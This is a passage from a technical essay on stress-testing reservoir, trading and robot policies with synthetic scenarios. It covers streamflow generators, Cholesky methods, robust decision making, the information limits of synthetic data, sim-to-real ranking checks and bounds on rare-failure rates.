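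A variant avoids fixed blocks by choosing each new value according to the one before it. *K-Nearest Neighbor Bootstrap (Lall and Sharma, 1996)* describes a method in which the tester finds the K recorded months most similar to the current one, picks one of them at random, and uses the value that followed it, so every simulated value still comes from the record. Closer matches are more likely to be picked. With K = 4, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from the closest match to the least close.

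### Random series with the record's correlations

A tester can also draw new values that have the record's averages, spreads and correlations. Suppose March inflow averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 15, April inflow averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.6. The Cholesky decomposition splits the correlation matrix R into a lower-triangular matrix L and its transpose. With semicolons separating the rows,

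R = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1] = L Lᵀ, where L = [1, 0; 0.6, 0.8]

Multiplying two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, by L gives

y₁ = z₁

y₂ = 0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂

The variance of y₂ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its correlation with y₁ is 0.6, as required. If z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 1, then y₂ = 1.7, so March inflow is 40 + 1.5 × 15 = 62.5 and April inflow is 50 + 1.7 × 20 = 84. With z₂ = 2.5, April inflow would be 108, above the recorded maximum of 90. For a full year, L has twelve rows, and each month combines its own random number with those of the earlier months.

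The older Thomas–Fiering model, which *Optimal Reservoir Operations using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2021) sets out, uses only the correlation between neighbouring months:

yₜ = β yₜ₋₁ + ε

where ε is random. If β is 0.6 all year, inflows twelve months apart have a correlation of 0.6¹², or about 0.002. Dry years then follow one another only by chance, so the model will understate long droughts if the real climate has a longer memory.

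*Kirsch (2013) Monthly Bootstrap Generator* describes a hybrid method that resamples the record's standardised deviations, instead of drawing normal numbers, and then applies the Cholesky step. A second matrix, shifted across the turn of the year, preserves the correlation between December and January. If no recorded deviation exceeds 2 standard deviations, April can reach at most 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 standard deviations above its mean, or 106 units. The generator can therefore exceed the recorded range, but it cannot produce the inflow of 140 that flooded the town in the earlier example. *Fill-and-Spill* used a Cholesky generator to add 100 synthetic years to Folsom's 65-year record, partly to include flows outside the observed range.

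When the draws come from a fitted distribution, the chance of an extreme depends heavily on the distribution the tester assumed. With an April mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, an inflow above 140 occurs about once in 290,000 years under a normal distribution, once in 1,600 years under a gamma distribution, and once in 480 years under a lognormal one. If inflows were strongly skewed, sixty Aprils of data would usually be enough to reject the normal distribution, but often not enough to choose between the other two.

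These methods also assume that the averages and correlations do not change over time. Giuliani, Herman and Quinn state this assumption for their code in *Kirsch-Nowak_Streamflow_Generator*. The code generates monthly flows with the Cholesky step, then divides them into days by scaling the daily flows of a recorded month.

### Switching regimes and learned patterns

A regime-switching generator first draws the regime for each period and then draws inputs that match it. *A Bayesian Surveillance Model to Track Variable Rainfall-Runoff Responses for Small Watersheds* (2021) uses a simple version for summer rain at Fall Creek. A day is rainy with probability 0.34 after a sunny day and 0.49 after a rainy day, and otherwise it is sunny. Rainfall on a rainy day is a random draw from the recorded amounts.

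Dry spells in this model last 1/0.34 ≈ 2.9 days on average, and only 0.04% of them last 20 days or more. A 92-day summer has about 19 dry spells, so fewer than one summer in a hundred would include one that long. If long dry spells are more common in reality, the model needs more states or a longer memory. *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* (2025) uses a more detailed version, which divides weekly inflow into several bands and varies the probabilities of moving between them by season.

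Regimes that last for years are harder to estimate because a record contains few switches between them. Suppose a record has 40 years of a wet regime, with three switches to a dry one. The estimated chance of a switch is 7.5% a year, which means an average wet period of 13 years. The 95% interval for that average runs from less than 5 years to about 65. A regime that never occurred in the record will be in the ensemble only if the tester adds it.

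Learned generators need fewer assumptions about the form of the data. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into artificial series, and the other learns to distinguish these from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real series and can then turn pure noise into a new series.

Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, used a generative adversarial network to reduce backtest overfitting. They trained the network on simulated prices, then judged 100 configurations of a strategy on the many price paths it generated instead of on a single price history. Depending on the strategy and the price process, 73 to 100 of the verdicts matched those from the true process. Testers can't make this comparison with real prices, because the true process is unknown.

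The type of network also affects how well simulated series match the data. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks on a standard random process and on energy fluctuations in simulated molecules. A diffusion model reproduced the data most consistently. A variational autoencoder, which also produces a whole series at once, matched the distribution of values but not their correlations over time. This would be a serious fault when simulating a reservoir, because a drought is a run of low values. The other two networks were trained to predict the next value. When the outcome depended heavily on chance, they tended to return its average, so their series varied too little.

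Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025) warn in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* that general-purpose training of a generator concentrates on the largest movements, such as the whole market rising or falling. But standard portfolio formulas divide expected returns by variance, so they are most sensitive to errors in small movements, such as changes in the price gap between two similar shares. If a generator halves the standard deviation of those changes, the formula makes the position four times as large. Cetingoz and Lehalle therefore recommend designing the generator for its intended use. They also ask whether someone who knows enough to do that could just build an ordinary statistical model.

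### Projections, scaled events and sweeps

Climate models compute future weather from physical equations and assumed greenhouse gas emissions. Other models convert the results to local rainfall and then to river flow. Herman and colleagues describe two ways to build an ensemble from such projections. A tester can fit a generator to the historical record and then adjust it by the projected changes, for example by lowering average inflow by 10% while keeping the correlations. Alternatively, the tester can fit the generator to the projections themselves, with parameters that change over time.

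Both approaches can produce conditions outside the record, but errors from every model in the chain carry into the scenarios. Cloud formation and local convection occur on scales much smaller than a global model's grid cells, which is one reason rainfall projections differ so much. Climate models also share components, so several similar projections are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

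Scaling a past extreme is much simpler because it requires no fitted model. For example, multiplying the worst recorded month by 1.5 turns an inflow of 90 into 135. The new flood has the same timing and shape as the old one, and the calculation doesn't estimate how likely it is.

If the policy uses forecasts, as the fitted reservoir rule does, every invented inflow needs a forecast too. A perfect forecast would make the test too easy. In *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025) find a recorded period with similar flows and scale the forecast for that period. For example, if the recorded inflow was 70 and its forecast was 60, an invented inflow of 140 receives a forecast of 120, which keeps the relative error the same. They found no sign in about 30 years of past forecasts that relative errors depend on the size of the flood, but it is uncertain whether this holds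 for much larger floods. They also limit the scaling, partly because unlimited scaling would make forecasts of floods many days away look too skilful.

A parameter sweep varies assumptions such as average inflow, the correlation between months, water demand or the reservoir's capacity. It can also change how the system responds, which an input generator cannot do without a change to the simulator. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 scenarios. Latin hypercube sampling needs fewer scenarios. It divides each range into, say, 200 equal slices and uses each slice once, so 200 scenarios cover every range evenly, although many combinations remain untested.

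A sweep also leaves the structure of the model unchanged. None of the water-planning studies that Herman and colleagues reviewed tried different simulator structures. The ensembles in those studies ranged from about ten scenarios to 100,000, which Herman and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have not agreed on how to design these tests.

### Probabilities or conditions

A tester who samples scenarios from an estimated distribution can interpret the results as probabilities. If the town floods in 2% of simulated years, the estimated yearly chance of a flood is 2%. This estimate depends on the generator and simulator being right, but the tester can use it to calculate expected costs or check the policy against a legal limit on flood risk.

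When scenarios cover a range of assumptions evenly, the share that end in a flood is not the probability of a flood, because it depends on the range the tester chose. In the month with storage at 80, a release of 26 and an inflow of 60, 140 − C units pass the town if silt has reduced capacity to C, so the town floods when C is below 90. Varying C evenly from 60 to 100 gives floods in 75% of scenarios, while varying it from 80 to 100 gives floods in 50%. The tester can conclude only that the town floods this month if capacity is below 90.

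Robust decision making, developed at the American research organisation RAND, starts from such conditional results. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis based on one best-estimate future. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. Analysts test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, then use the results to identify the scenarios that matter to the decision and to find strategies that are robust and can adapt (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

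The reservoir's operator, the town and the analysts would first agree on what counts as a failure, which release rules to compare and which quantities are uncertain. The analysts would then run every rule in every scenario and look for the conditions that lead to failure. If one rule fails whenever capacity is below 90, the group can discuss how soon silt might reduce capacity to that level, or add a rule that keeps more space free as silt builds up. The analysts would then rerun the scenarios with the revised set of rules.

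Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that pursuing better predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change. Herman and colleagues are less sure that a tester can do without probabilities. Any comparison that combines results across an ensemble gives each scenario a weight, even if the weights are equal. The effect of equal weights also depends on the scale used to space the scenarios. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe drought is somewhere between 1% and 10%. Spacing the scenarios evenly by probability puts half of them above 5.5%, while spacing them evenly by average waiting time, from 10 to 100 years, puts only 9% there.

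This objection applies to the share of scenarios in which a policy fails, but much less to the conditions under which it fails. In the earlier cost example, the cautious policy became cheaper when more than 15% of years were dry. That threshold doesn't depend on how many scenarios fall on either side of it. People who disagree about the probability of a dry year can still accept the 15% threshold, and they may find that all their estimates are above it.

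The two approaches can also be combined. A tester might choose 50 combinations of average inflow and reservoir capacity and simulate 100 random inflow series for each, or 5,000 in all. For each combination, the share of series in which the policy fails estimates the probability of failure under those assumptions. To average these into an overall probability, the tester would also need to estimate how likely each combination is.

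### More simulated years do not lengthen the record

Suppose annual inflow has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, and years are independent. The standard error of the mean from a 60-year record is then

30% / √60 ≈ 3.9%

A tester fits a generator to this record and simulates 10,000 years. The noise in the simulated mean is only 30%/√10,000 = 0.3%, but the simulation converges on the generator's mean, which is estimated from 60 years of data and still has a standard error of 3.9%. Reducing that error to 1% would take 900 years of real measurements. As with daily returns, dependence makes a record less informative, and a correlation of 0.2 between successive years would raise the standard error from 3.9% to about 4.7%.

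Small errors in the mean inflow can have large effects on the frequency of failures. If a dry year is one with less than half the estimated mean inflow, and inflows are normally distributed, the generator produces dry years 4.8% of the time. Simulating 10,000 years estimates this frequency to within about 0.4 percentage points. But the 95% range for the true mean extends 7.6% either side of the estimate. The true frequency of dry years would be 7.9% at the low end of that range and 2.7% at the high end. Errors in the estimated standard deviation would widen this range of frequencies further.

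Cetingoz and Lehalle prove a general version of this result, which also covers statistics such as variances and correlations. Let a be the difference between the value that the generator implies and the true value, and let m be the number of synthetic observations. For a simple average, the chance that the synthetic estimate is within b of the truth is approximately

Φ[(a + b)√m/σ] − Φ[(a − b)√m/σ]

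where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation. If the generator's mean is 3.9% too high and the tester wants to be within 3% of the truth, the chance is 37% with 60 synthetic years, 17% with 1,000 and 0.1% with 10,000. Whenever the generator's error is larger than the tolerance, this probability falls to zero as m grows.

The generator's error is the same for every sample size. Cetingoz and Lehalle nevertheless conclude that too much synthetic data introduces a bias, and they mention a rule of thumb from bootstrapping that the synthetic sample should be about as large as the original. The smaller sample comes within 3% more often, but only because its noise sometimes cancels the generator's error. The typical error, √(a² + σ²/m), falls from 5.5% with 60 synthetic years to 3.9% with 10,000. Generating a large sample is therefore harmless if the tester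 reports the 3.9% as well as the 0.3% sampling error.

Herman and colleagues note that the tester can also build this uncertainty into the ensemble. Before simulating each scenario, the tester draws a new mean from a distribution with a standard deviation of 3.9%. The average frequency of dry years hardly changes (4.9% instead of 4.8%), but some scenarios now have nearly three times as many dry years as others. A policy that works only if the estimated mean is correct will fail in the drier scenarios.

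Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, reach the same limit through Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity θ. If X is the record and S the synthetic data generated from it, their joint probability is

p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The second factor doesn't contain θ, because the generator used only X. It therefore disappears from the derivative that defines Fisher information, so X and S together contain exactly as much information about θ as X alone. In the inflow example, that information is 60/30² = 1/15, so no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 15, which corresponds to the standard error of 3.9%.

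A result from Huang and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Statistics from the model's synthetic series were as accurate as estimates from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of the original simulation, which is 2.5 to 5 times the training data. Adding synthetic data stopped improving accuracy after about 4 nanoseconds, while further runs of the original simulation continued to reduce the error.

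Huang and colleagues explain that the model smoothed out some of the noise in a short sample while introducing a small bias, and did not create information. Fitting a distribution to the reservoir's inflows can do the same. Counting dry years in a 60-year record estimates their frequency with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Fitting a normal distribution and calculating the frequency from it reduces the standard error to about 2.0 points, as if the record were nearly twice as long. This improvement depends on inflows being close to normal, which the tester assumed rather than learned from the data.

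### Knowledge from outside the record

A generator can provide more information than the record if it includes knowledge from other sources. Dale and colleagues describe synthetic data as a way to add such knowledge to a model. Their example is a series of coin tosses recorded by a faulty process that drops every second head. An analyst who knows about the fault can correct a record of 20 heads and 40 tails by adding 20 heads. Similarly, a river gauge that washes away in large floods will leave them out of the record. The remaining measurements may look normal, so the tester has to learn about the missing floods from the gauge's maintenance history.

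Physics can supply the equations of a climate model or a single adjustment to a statistical generator. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. A tester who assumes that the largest inflows grow at the same rate would raise the recorded maximum from 90 to about 103 for two degrees of warming. This assumption is rough, because river flow also depends on snow, soil moisture and where the storm falls, but it draws on physics as well as the 60 years of records.

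Older proxy data can extend the record itself. Tree rings are wider in wet years, so researchers can estimate river flow for centuries before anyone measured it. Suppose tree rings explain 60% of the variation in annual inflow and cover 460 years, including the 60 measured ones. The standard error of the mean is then about

30% × √(0.4/60 + 0.6/460) ≈ 2.7%

which is what 125 years of direct measurements would give. The calculation assumes that the relationship between rings and flow has stayed the same, and that there was one constant mean to estimate. Herman and colleagues compare tree-ring estimates, measurements and climate projections for California's Sacramento River, and find that flow statistics have always varied from one 50-year window to another. Old data may therefore be more useful for showing how far a 50-year average can drift than for estimating one long-run mean.

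Records from other places can add information too. Huang and colleagues suggest training a generator on several systems, with a description of each, so that it can simulate a new one. For reservoirs, this could mean training on many rivers and describing each by its area, altitude and climate. Huang and colleagues warn that such a generator can produce wrong results with high confidence for a system unlike those in its training data.

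Modelers usually include expert judgement as a prior distribution. Suppose hydrologists expect average inflow over the coming decades to be 90% of the recorded mean, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The record gives an estimate of 100%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 96%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The generator draws its mean inflow from this combined distribution.

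The lower error is justified only if the experts' view is independent of the record. If they formed it by studying the same 60 years, the calculation counts those years twice, and the ensemble will be too narrow. Dale and colleagues raise the same problem for synthetic data from a third party. A tester who combines such data with a local record needs to know how much real data the third party used, and whether that data included the local record.

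## Checking the generator and the simulator

A failure in a simulated scenario may come from the policy, or from a generator or simulator that doesn't resemble the real system. Errors in the generator or simulator can also hide a real weakness in the policy. Testers can compare both with historical data, compare a policy's scores on real and synthetic data, and check whether policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality.

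### Statistics outside the fit

A generator fitted to the monthly averages, spreads and correlations of inflow should reproduce those figures, so a match mainly shows that the code works. The lowest three-year total is a better test because the fit did not use it. The tester simulates 1,000 series, each as long as the 60-year record, and finds the lowest three-year total in each. If only 10 of the 1,000 are as low as the recorded one, the generator probably produces too few long droughts. A tester who checks 20 such statistics should expect about one to fall outside its central 95% range by chance.

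Comparing synthetic data with the training record also favours generators that copy it. Cetingoz and Lehalle trained a generator on about 12 years of daily returns for 433 American shares. They also fitted a simple heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t, to each share's returns. The fitted distributions were more than twice as close to the training returns as the generator was, but slightly further than the generator from the returns of the next 605 days.

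Those later returns are also a weak standard, because a period of 605 days may not contain a crash. The median kurtosis of the shares was 11.8 in the training years, 3.4 in the later period and 4.7 in the synthetic data. The generator's tails are therefore much too thin compared with the training years and slightly too heavy compared with the later period. Cetingoz and Lehalle question whether a poor result on such a short test is enough to reject a model.

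### The simulator against past behaviour

To check the simulator, the tester can run the old operator's releases through it and compare the resulting storage with the record. This test is fair only for years that were not used to set the simulator's adjustable parameters. The tester should also look at the difficult months separately, because an error of 20 units in each of ten flood months adds less than 0.3 units to the average monthly error over 60 years.

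A simulator can reproduce the whole record and still be wrong about what a new policy would do. Suppose the old operator always released half the water in storage, so u = 0.5S, and the reservoir never spilled. Three equations for the next month's storage then fit the record equally well:

S′ = S + Q − u

S′ = 0.5S + Q

S′ = Q + u

With storage at 80, inflow of 30 and the operator's release of 40, all three formulas give a new storage of 70. For a release of 26, they give 84, 70 and 56, and only the first is right. In the second, the release has no effect, and in the third, releasing more water leaves more in the reservoir. An engineer would reject the third at once, but training a neural network on this record alone does not favor the first formula over the others. To distinguish them using data, the tester needs months in which the operator departed from the usual rule, perhaps because a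 gate was under repair.

### Scoring one policy on real and synthetic data

A generator can match most overall statistics and still omit what the policy depends on. Suppose two shares have daily returns with a standard deviation of 1% each and a correlation of 0.98. Their common movement accounts for 99% of the total variance. A generator that produces only this common movement gives each share a standard deviation of 0.995% and a correlation of 1, both close to the real values. But a policy that buys one share and bets against the other earns or loses money only when the gap between them changes. The daily change in that gap has a standard deviation of 0.2% in the real data and is always zero in the synthetic data.

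Cetingoz and Lehalle show why ordinary training tends towards this error. They describe returns as a sum of independent directions, each a weighted combination of shares. They cite a theorem for the simplest case, in which returns are normally distributed and the generator is linear with k random inputs. In that case, the best generator under a standard training objective reproduces the k directions with the largest variance and omits the rest. Neural networks are more complicated, but their training objectives are similar.

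The portfolio has the opposite priority, because its formula divides by variance. If a generator gets direction k wrong by an angle ε, mixing it with the largest direction, the squared error in the portfolio is proportional to

(1/λₖ − 1/λ₁)² sin² ε

where λ is the variance of each direction. Suppose the largest direction has a variance of 100 and two others have variances of 10 and 1, with equal expected returns. The same angular error then produces a squared portfolio error 121 times as large in the smallest direction as in the middle one.

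Cetingoz and Lehalle designed their generator to reduce this problem, then tested it with a simple rule that buys the fifth of shares with the worst recent returns. A second version also bets against the fifth with the best returns, which removes most of the exposure to the whole market. These are the Sharpe ratios when "recent" means the last five days:

| Version | Training years | Synthetic data, median (95% interval) | Later period |
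|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only | 1.15 | 1.02 (0.56 to 1.59) | 0.67 |
| Buys and bets against | 0.75 | 0.08 (−0.46 to 0.83) | 0.77 |

The first version scores nearly the same on the synthetic data as on the historical data, but the second version loses almost all its advantage. Either the generator missed a real pattern or the historical result was partly luck. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because this strategy's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.3 even with 12 years of data. Resampling blocks of the historical record gave a median score of 0.70, but resampling would have given scores close to the historical one even if that result had been pure luck.

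### Retraining a generator on its own output

Cetingoz and Lehalle get around the unknown truth by creating a case in which they know it:

1. Train a generator on the real record.
2. Use it to produce one artificial record of the same length, here 12 years.
3. Train a second generator of the same design on the artificial record.
4. Compare the strategy's score under the second generator with its true score under the first.

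The tester can estimate the true score as precisely as needed by simulating more data from the first generator. If the design can't recover a pattern that its own output contains, the tester has little reason to trust it to recover a similar pattern in real data.

For the version of the rule that both buys and bets against shares, the second generator's median Sharpe ratios were close to the true values when the rule looked back 13 or 17 trading days. The medians were 0.07 and 0.05, against true values of 0.06 and 0.12. When the rule looked back more than a month, the medians were 0.2 to 0.4 too low. Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that the design should probably not be used for periods longer than 21 trading days.

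The paper describes the results for shorter periods as more satisfactory, but its largest error is at one day, where the second generator gave 1.06 and the true value was 0.45. All the true values it lists lie inside the second generator's 95% intervals. The paper reports only one retraining, on one artificial record, so some of the errors may come from that record rather than the design. Repeating the procedure on several artificial records would help separate the two.

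A generator can pass this check and still be unrealistic. Suppose a reservoir generator draws each year's inflow independently. Its artificial record contains no persistent droughts, so a second generator of the same design would easily learn from it and pass, even if the real river has droughts that last for years. The check can find designs that fail to learn from a record of this length, but it cannot detect a wrong assumption that both generators share.

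### Synthetic forecasts at Lake Mendocino

If a reservoir policy uses forecasts, the tester can run it with the actual forecasts for a past period and then with synthetic forecasts for the same days. Brodeur and colleagues made this comparison in their 2024 study of Lake Mendocino, in northern California. They followed it with the California study in which they scaled past forecasts to fit new floods.

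The Lake Mendocino policy receives 61 possible inflow sequences for the next 14 days. It releases water if too many of them would take the lake above a set level. The number allowed is zero for the first five days and rises for later days. The actual forecasts were hindcasts for 1985 to 2010, which a fixed version of the forecasting system produced for those past dates.

The 2024 study built two generators of synthetic forecasts. One imitated the river forecasts directly. The other imitated the weather forecasts and passed them through the real river-forecasting model, which took much more computing time. Both matched the overall accuracy and spread of the actual forecasts fairly well for the largest tenth of inflows. With the actual forecasts, the policy never sent water over the emergency spillway. With synthetic ones, it did so in five floods:

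| Flood | Spills, river-forecast generator | Spills, weather-forecast generator |
|---|---|---|
| February 1986 | 70 of 100 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| January 1995 | 23 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| January 1997 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| February 1998 | 19 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| December 2005 | 95 of 100 | 5 of 10 |

In 1986, a false alarm helped the policy. Several days before the flood, the actual forecasts wrongly predicted a large inflow. The policy responded with the maximum release, so the lake had room for the flood on 18 February. The synthetic forecasts rarely contained such false alarms, because the generators made errors roughly proportional to the observed flow, and the flow on those days was low. Similar false alarms preceded three of the other four floods.

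The spills therefore have two explanations. The policy may have been lucky in the forecasts it received, which its developers had also used to calibrate it. The generators also made large false alarms too rare. The 2024 study says both probably played a part, and suggests that the policy might be vulnerable when no false alarm precedes a flood. Because of the generators' bias, the shares of runs that spilled are poor estimates of the real probability of a spill.

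The study also ran the policy on inflows from 1948 to 1984, for which no actual forecasts exist. Some runs spilled in each of three events. Most runs got safely through the peak of the December 1964 flood, the largest on record downstream, but about a quarter then spilled during a smaller inflow on 7 January 1965 because the lake had not emptied enough in between.

In the later study, Brodeur and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test. If the synthetic forecasts are realistic, the run with actual forecasts should look like one more random draw from the synthetic runs. With 100 synthetic runs, the run with actual forecasts should have only about a 1% chance of having the lowest storage on a given day.

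They applied this test to simplified models of five reservoirs. At Oroville, before the flood of January 1997, storage in the run with actual forecasts fell lower than in any of the 100 runs from the older river-forecast generator, but stayed within the range of runs from the newer scaling method. The policy spilled in all 100 of the older generator's runs and in 38% of the newer method's. The 38% is more credible, but it isn't a forecast for the real dam because the study deliberately reserved no space for floods. Both methods largely failed to reproduce a drawdown on 22 December that followed another false alarm.

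The newer method did better overall across the five reservoirs, each tested with three limits on releases. But storage changes slowly, so the many days around one flood provide little more evidence than a single observation. Neither method has been compared with the human-adjusted forecasts that operators also use.

### How optimisation exploits simulator errors

An optimiser that searches for the best simulated score favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose silt has reduced the reservoir's capacity to 90, but the simulator still uses 100. The goal is to store as much water as possible without flooding the town, and the largest monthly inflow in the scenarios is 90. In the simulator, the reservoir can safely start a month at 60, because only 60 + 90 − 100 = 50 units must pass the town. With the real capacity of 90, 60 units must pass, and the town floods.

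A more cautious rule that starts at 45 would be safe in both cases. The simulator shows no floods under either rule, so the optimiser chooses the one that stores 15 more units. Testing on 10,000 new scenarios with the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the capacity would be wrong in all of them. With a worse simulator, such as the third storage equation above, an optimiser would find a rule that fills the reservoir by releasing water.

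If the simulator's errors vary from policy to policy, then among ten release rules with the same true cost, the one whose cost it underestimates most will look best. The same selection effect occurs when a rule gets lucky in a backtest, but simulating more years doesn't reduce the simulator's errors.

If a second simulator's errors are independent of the first one's, rescoring the winner on it will, on average, remove the winner's whole false advantage. If the two simulators' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, about half of the false advantage remains. Using separate teams and separate code does not make the errors independent if both simulators rely on the same outdated survey of the basin. The tester should keep the second simulator out of the search, since an optimiser with access to both can exploit whatever errors they share.

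The two Lake Mendocino generators gave different results for December 2005. One produced spills in 95% of runs and the other in half, so at least one was wrong. Their agreement about 1986 was less informative, because both were trained on the same 25 years of forecasts and both produced false alarms too rarely.

In the Puffer trial, a video-streaming algorithm trained in an emulator did badly on the live site. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), a robotics study, notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve real performance by optimising a simulated score. It uses many randomly generated scenes instead of a close copy of one real scene. This should prevent a policy from overfitting to the peculiarities of one scene, but the policy could still exploit an error in the physics that all the scenes share.

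### Simulated and real rankings

The most direct check is to run several policies both in simulation and in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that such paired measurements are necessary because realistic images alone don't show that a simulator predicts real performance. The driving studies described earlier mostly compare one kind of simulation with another, but several recent robotics ones include real robots.

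Researchers use three main measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation r measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the simulated and real ranks of result i, and N is the number of results. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) accounts for how much a wrong order matters. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in score among them. The MMRV is the average of these differences, so zero means that the simulator made no ranking errors.

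Combining results from several tasks can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose two policies really succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. The simulator gives 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one. It ranks the wrong policy first on both tasks, yet r is 0.96 because success rates are much higher on the easy task both in simulation and in reality. Spearman's ρ is 0.6, and the MMRV within each task is 10 percentage points. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and also reports the MMRV for individual tasks.

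Recent results are more encouraging for ranking policies than for predicting their absolute scores. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation and compared three policies on two tasks. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with r of 0.98 and 0.99, but most simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. A random ordering of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct, so two correct rankings are only moderate evidence.

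*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) used a simulator to compare two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and correctly identified the better policy in eight of them. Random guesses would do that well only 2% of the time. However, all nine comparisons involve the same two policies, so if one is better in almost every case, a simulator biased towards it would score well even if it were inaccurate. In the ninth case, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. Confirming a real difference of 5 points would take about 700 trials per policy, so the true order is uncertain, but the second policy's simulated rate was clearly wrong, at nearly 40 points too high. The average error across all the results was 31 points, which is too large to judge whether a policy meets a required success rate.

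Learned world models replace hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts how a scene will respond to the robot's actions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four types of policy on four tasks and found strong positive correlations between simulated and real performance, though scores were slightly higher in simulation. The comparison included partly trained versions of each policy, which are probably easier to rank than finished ones. Each task had only 20 starting positions, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The study reasonably limits its claim to policies that differ substantially.

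Testers who check a simulator only on success rates cannot assume that it ranks policies correctly on safety. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on household tasks with explicit safety rules, such as not spilling or tipping things over. In simulation, 6–21% of successful runs broke a rule, and two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke one. On a real robot arm, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones, the results partly agreed with those from simulation. Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation can give useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems.

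Comparisons with reality also take a lot of work, which limits how many conditions they can cover. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its rankings against reality on only one task because it is difficult to recreate the scenes, textures and camera positions accurately. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both.

### Checks under new conditions

All these checks use conditions that have already occurred or that researchers can recreate, so relying on the models under new conditions means extrapolating. The world-model study, for example, drew its starting positions from the simulator's own training distribution. Brodeur and colleagues point out that forecast errors may change if a river basin shifts from snowmelt to rain. Synthetic forecasts based on past errors could then be wrong even if they had passed every test.

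Some extrapolations have better support than others. In any climate, water that enters the reservoir must stay, evaporate, leak or leave through the dam, so the storage equation has a physical basis even at water levels that have never been observed. A fitted relationship between snowpack and inflow has much less support once most of the snow has gone.

Good agreement under ordinary conditions can also hide an error that matters only in extreme ones. In the silted reservoir with a capacity of 90, suppose monthly inflow has not exceeded 80 units since the silt built up. A rule that starts each month at 60 and releases 50 never stores more than 90. The simulator, with its capacity of 100, therefore predicts storage exactly and correctly ranks this rule above the cautious one that starts at 45. If 90 units arrive, the first rule floods the town, and the cautious rule is better.

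## Finding failures in the ensemble and comparing policies

Once the generator and simulator have passed their checks, the tester can use them to find scenarios where a policy fails and to choose between policies that fail in different scenarios. The simplest approach is to draw scenarios at random and count the failures.

### When nothing fails

If each independent scenario has a probability p of ending in failure, the chance that all N scenarios pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

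(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So 10,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03%. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million clean runs.

The runs have to be independent, and the developer must not have tuned the policy on them. Suppose a tester drew the earlier ensemble's 50 combinations of average inflow and capacity at random. If failure depends only on the combination, the ensemble's 5,000 runs count as only 50 independent runs, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.06%.

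The limit also applies only to the generator's distribution. Suppose the generator omits a regime that has a 5% probability, and the policy fails half the time in that regime. The true failure rate is then at least

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

or more than 80 times the 0.03% limit. A million clean runs would lower the limit to 0.0003%, but the true rate would still be at least 2.5%. A cautious tester could assume that the policy always fails in omitted conditions and add their probability to the limit. To claim a total below 0.1%, the tester would then need evidence that everything the generator omits has a combined probability below 0.07%.

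Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than putting a limit on it. If a policy fails with probability p and the rate is estimated by counting failures in N runs, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(Np)), which grows as failures get rarer. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of an event with probability 0.001, which takes ten million random samples to estimate with a relative error of 1%.

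### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling, which can also reweight logged decisions, reduces the number of runs. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that produces more failures than the generator's distribution p₀, then corrects for this with weights:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × 1(scenario xᵢ fails)

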